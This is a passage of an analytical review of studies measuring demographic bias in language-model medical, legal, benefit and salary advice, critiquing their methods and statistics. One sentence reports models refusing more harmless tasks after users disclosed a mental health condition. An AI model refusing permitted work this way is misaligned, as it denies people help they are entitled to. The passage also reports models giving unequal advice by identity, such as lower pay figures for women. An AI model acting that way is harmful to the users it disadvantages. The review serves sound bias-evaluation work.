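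Chang and co-authors put 38 prompts to four models from 2024 or earlier, and reviewers with medical training judged the answers. They found little overall difference between prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and prompts that didn't. Depending on the model, 43% to 62% of answers were inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't. The most common fault tended to be inaccuracy, which could harm any patient. The reviewers did see more severe bias in answers to prompts that mentioned an identity, so the errors may differ even though the rates are similar. Only 21 prompts mentioned an identity and 17 did not, so chance could produce a gap of about 30 percentage points for any one model.

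### The same patient under different labels

Most studies of medical advice change the description of the patient in a written case and keep the clinical facts the same. Mahmud Omar and co-authors published the best-known example in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account by Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

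A patient's background sometimes changed how urgently the models would treat the patient, which tests they ordered and whether they suggested a mental health evaluation. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care or invasive procedures without a clinical reason. Chang and colleagues report that the models recommended mental health care for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate.

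These models could fail low-income patients by recommending too few tests and homeless patients by recommending too many interventions. Unnecessary procedures carry risks, and a needless psychiatric referral can delay the search for a physical cause. An evaluator who counted more care as better care would instead conclude that the models favour homeless patients.

Mount Sinai describes these effects one label at a time. Two later studies, which share some of the same researchers, give separate figures for combined labels. In the first, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, wrote 100 cases of patients with digestive complaints. Each case had 33 labelled versions and one with no label. Ten models answered four questions about every version, which gave 136,000 answers. Labels made the most difference to whether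 the models recommended a mental health assessment:

| Label | Odds ratio compared with no label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 1.63 | 1.33 to 1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23 to 1.84 |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21 to 1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21 to 1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18 to 1.77 |

An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a referral rate of 20% to about 27%. The combined labels had roughly the same effect as "low income" or "unemployed" alone, so these figures don't show that combinations are worse, though they don't rule it out. To find an interaction for Black transgender women, an evaluator also needs results for patients described only as Black and only as transgender women. Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that crossing all the attributes might have revealed patterns their labels missed.

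*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 emergency cases of dizziness, again in 34 versions, and collected 2.04 million answers. Unlike in the first study, the models recommended mental health care less often for Black transgender women than for patients with no label, by 12.2 percentage points. The drop was 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 7.7 for patients described only as homeless. Adding "Black" to "homeless" therefore changed the result by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error (about 2.6 points if the two estimates are independent).

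The models also recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, whereas in the study by Omar and co-authors high-income patients got more scans. Differences in the medical complaint, the models or the wording of the labels could explain these reversals, and running both sets of cases on the same models would help narrow down the cause. Until then, it is too broad to conclude that models send transgender patients to psychiatrists.

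In the dizziness cases, the gaps shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that models rely more on labels when they have less other information.

### Fully crossed data without a test of combinations

Two other studies tested every combination of their attributes, so their data could show whether combinations matter. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write nursing care plans for one scene, in which a heart patient gets upset and insults a nurse who has failed to insert a drip. Combining sex, age, residence, education and income gave 96 patient profiles, and the model wrote 100 plans for each.

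The researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan contained. Nearly every plan covered communication and emotional support, whoever the patient was, but other themes varied. Plans were 62% more likely to mention family support if the patient was elderly, and 23% more likely if the patient was rural. The difference for elderly patients could be justified, since some need a relative's help. It is harder to see why rural patients would need more family support after a failed needle insertion.

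Experienced nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. They rated plans for low-income patients 0.33 points more complete than plans for middle-income patients, and plans for high-income patients about the same as middle-income ones. But low-income plans were 10% less likely than high-income plans to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, so an evaluator who only counted themes might have concluded that the model gave poor patients worse plans. The patient's education had no significant effect on any rating, in contrast to the accuracy losses for less educated users described earlier.

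Bai and colleagues' figures offer little support for their conclusion that the model wrote less safe plans for socially advantaged patients. Urban patients' plans scored 0.09 points lower for safety than rural patients' plans, but income made no difference, and men's plans scored 0.34 points higher than women's, by far the largest safety gap. All 9,600 plans concern the same scene, so the results might not hold for other patients with different problems.

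In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard, testing whether answers got worse and not just whether they changed. They took 19 teaching cases for which experts had already ranked the likely diagnoses, and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Three Chinese models answered all 32 versions of each case 25 times. The researchers then checked how high each model ranked the experts' first choice.

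Changing at least one attribute significantly moved the correct diagnosis up or down the list in 11 of the 19 cases. Sex did so in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two. Insured patients did better in both of the cases where insurance mattered, but the other attributes showed no consistent direction. The average effect over all 19 cases could therefore be close to zero even though many patients would get a worse list of diagnoses. Referrals to other hospitals did show a clear direction, as the models made them more often for ethnic minority, low-income and uninsured patients.

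Neither study used its crossed data to look for interactions. Bai and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each attribute, and Liu and colleagues compared groups on one attribute at a time. The nursing data include 100 plans for every profile, so they could be used to test whether, for example, elderly rural women get different themes than their age, residence and sex would separately predict. The 500 rated plans include only about five per profile, which is too few for such a test.

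### When the patient is the one asking

All the clinical cases above describe a patient to a professional, so they don't show how an assistant would answer that patient. A doctor supplies examination findings in medical language and can reject a bad suggestion. A homeless man writing for himself may leave out the most important symptom, may not mention that he is homeless, and has nobody to check the reply. If labels matter more when a case is vague, as the dizziness study suggests, gaps could be larger for users than for described patients. But an assistant may not know which groups the user belongs to, which would make the gaps smaller.

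Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added each of their first-person questions to the end of 8,011 real chats by 1,396 people who had reported their own demographics. The questions asked whether a symptom needed medical attention, whether the user had a certain legal right or qualified for a US government benefit, and what starting salary to expect. A fifth set covered politically charged facts. A doctor checked that the right answer to each medical question didn't depend on the user's demographics. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered with yes, no or a number.

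| Advice | Differences in both models | Differences in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Seek medical attention | In general, more often for non-White than White users, but less often for users of mixed ethnicity | Qwen3: less often for non-binary users than for men |
| Legal answer that favours the user | None consistent | Llama 3: more often for women and non-binary users than for men. Qwen3: more often for Black users and less often for users of mixed ethnicity than for White users |
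| Eligible for the benefit | Less often for women and non-binary users than for men | |
| Starting salary | Lower for non-White than White users | Llama 3: higher for women than for men. Qwen3: higher for non-binary users than for men |

Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on nearly half of the medical questions, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. But the average differences were small. The largest salary gap was just over $400. On the paper's charts, most of the yes-or-no gaps appear to lie within 0.1 of zero in log odds, which is at most 2.5 percentage points. With thousands of chats, even a difference that small can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so a typical question would probably show smaller gaps.

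The researchers scored consistency, not correctness, so the table doesn't show who got worse advice. If a model tells too many people that they qualify for a benefit, the women it tells less often may be getting more accurate answers. The benefit questions included all the relevant facts about the user, so scoring the answers against the actual rules would be an easy improvement.

The title attributes the differences to how people talk, but some users may also have stated their identity outright, and different groups may have discussed different subjects. Neplenbroek and co-authors found that the topic of an earlier chat predicted a model's advice better than the user's demographics did.

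A single attribute can also be a misleading label. Most Black participants came from Africa, and most African participants were Black, so the results for "Black users" may not apply to Black Americans. Kearney and colleagues controlled for some other attributes in most comparisons, but left combinations of identities to future work.

None of these studies tests how an assistant supports a user who writes about her own distress. The clinical studies instead test whether a model would refer a patient described to it. Yildirim found that models refused more harmless tasks after a user disclosed a mental health condition, which is one reason to test how they support distressed users.

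An evaluator could send the same message about sleeplessness and hopelessness many times, changing only the user's subgroup. Clinicians would list in advance what every reply must contain, such as a question about the user's safety and a way to reach urgent help. Any phone number given should match the user's country, but the question about safety should appear in every reply.

### What to ask for in a pay negotiation

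The largest gaps in advice to current users concern pay. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 requests for help with negotiating a job offer, keeping the candidates' qualifications and jobs the same. In the first of two experiments, the user stated a gender in open-ended prompts modelled on professionals' real use of a negotiation coach. The models suggested $2,408 more on average to men, and the figure was higher for men at both ages and in all three occupations tested.

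The second experiment signalled gender only through a first name and matching pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries to men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. Born and colleagues put little weight on the average gap of $5,820 because it depends on which models a study includes.

The models also recommended different priorities to men and women. In the open-ended advice, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in answers to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in answers to men. When the models in the second experiment ranked 25 terms of employment, they put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. The researchers then asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a caregiver and which with a breadwinner. The more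 strongly people associated a term with a caregiver, the higher the models tended to rank it for women compared with men (rank correlation 0.71).

The requests said nothing about children or preferences, so the models could only have based this difference on gender. Many women do value parental leave, which might be a reason to tailor the advice, but they would lose little if the assistant mentioned it to everyone. A woman who never hears about company shares may not think to ask for them. The salary gap can't be defended as tailoring, since the qualifications were identical.

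Born and colleagues used only names associated with White people, so their experiments can't show whether Black women get lower figures than their race and gender separately predict. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) included combined identities. Users told older models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini who they were, then asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between groups that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status, 111 were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The figures were often substantially lower for women than for men, and mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates.

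The researchers then combined the labels with the highest average salaries into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". This is a poor test of an interaction because the two users differ in three attributes, each of which had already shown a gap. A proper test would need all eight combinations of the three pairs of labels.

In the same paper, the researchers also told models to answer 1,800 exam questions as a person with one of these identities, and only 2 of 720 comparisons remained significant after correction. This was role-play, so it is weak evidence of how models treat users, but it shows that a model can perform almost equally across identities on a knowledge test and still give unequal advice about pay.

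The studies disagree on whether models recommend higher or lower salaries to women. In the study by Kearney and colleagues, Llama 3 70B recommended slightly higher salaries to women, while in the newer study a later version of the same model recommended lower ones. The inputs also differed, since the first model had to infer who the user was from a whole chat and the second was given a name and pronouns. The gaps were much smaller with real chats, at most a few hundred dollars in both Kearney and colleagues' study and the one by Neplenbroek and co-authors. An assistant that stores a user's name or gender may therefore pose a greater risk for pay advice than one that has only the user's writing to go on, though none of these studies compared the two on the same models.

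### Agreement between models

Whether a bias carries over from one model to another depends on the subject. Kearney and colleagues compared the direction of the gaps in Llama 3 and Qwen3 across all their identity groups. For medical advice, the gaps mostly ran in the same direction in both models (a correlation of 0.68). For legal information, they tended to run in opposite directions (−0.52), so an organisation that switched models to protect one group could disadvantage another.

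Wang and colleagues found a similar split among seven recent models in their study of childhood obesity. They asked each model which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity, telling it that the children differed in only one attribute. They asked about six topics, such as diet and sleep. When both children shared a risk factor, the models chose the low-income child over the high-income one in 40 of 42 decisions. They chose the Hispanic child over the White child in 33, and the Black child over the White child in 29. ChatGPT was the exception on race, answering "equal" in all six comparisons of Black and White children.

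The models differed when comparing urban and rural children. Claude and Qwen chose the rural child on all six topics, while DeepSeek chose the urban child on four. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between Western and Chinese models, but Qwen is Chinese. They also report that all seven models agreed on 8 of 36 comparisons, although their own results contain exceptions to at least three of those eight.

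Agreement between models doesn't show whether an answer is right. Obesity is more common among low-income, Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so a model that names these groups is repeating a true statistic. But much of that difference comes from conditions such as access to healthy food, which the question held equal, so "equal" is arguably the better answer for race. The study covered risk and not care, so it can't show whether a Black child's parents would get worse advice. It also never combined two attributes.

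Pooling results from several models can hide differences between them. Levartovsky and colleagues combined the answers of ten models and did not examine how the models differed, so gaps in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A patient or user normally gets advice from one model at a time, and that model could have a gap even if the pooled figure is zero.
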